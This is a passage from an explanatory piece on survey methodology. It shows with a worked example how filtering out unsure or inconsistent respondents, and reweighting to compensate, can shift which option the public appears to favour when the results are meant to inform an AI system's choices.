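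Filtering can also change which option wins if some groups are less sure than others. A survey might include 800 people with no experience of kidney disease and 200 who have cared for a relative on dialysis. The carers may find the choice harder because they can picture what it would mean for both patients.

| | No experience | Carers |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | 200 |
| Share who are unsure | 10% | 40% |
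| Respondents left after filtering | 720 | 120 |
| Share who prefer A | 45% | 75% |

If the unsure people in each group lean the same way as the rest of their group, filtering lowers support for A from 51% to 49%. The drop comes entirely from the carers' share of respondents falling from 20% to 14%.

The developer could give the remaining carers more weight, so that they count for 20% again. That restores the original result only if the carers who were unsure lean the same way as those who were sure. The developer also has to know which groups to adjust for, and the background characteristics that Ghafouri and colleagues checked did little to predict who was consistent. The people a filter removes may have little in common except that they weigh more considerations, and weighting by background wouldn't bring back that way of thinking. Interviewees who changed their minds while explaining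 their reasons would be among the first removed.

Boerstler and colleagues recruited through an online platform and, before asking any questions, excluded anyone whose approval rating there was below 98% or who had completed fewer than 50 earlier tasks. Such rules help keep out careless respondents, so in a study of stability, carelessness is less likely to explain the results. But they also exclude everyone who is new to online surveys, so a developer who used them to learn what the public values would hear only from experienced survey-takers.

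Even a developer who removes only answers that seem careless should check whose answers were removed and whether removing them changed the result, as it did for some harm labels when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters. If restoring the unsure answers changes the winning option, the survey hasn't shown which option people favour. The system should then ask more questions if there is time, and otherwise use the fallback the developer chose in advance.
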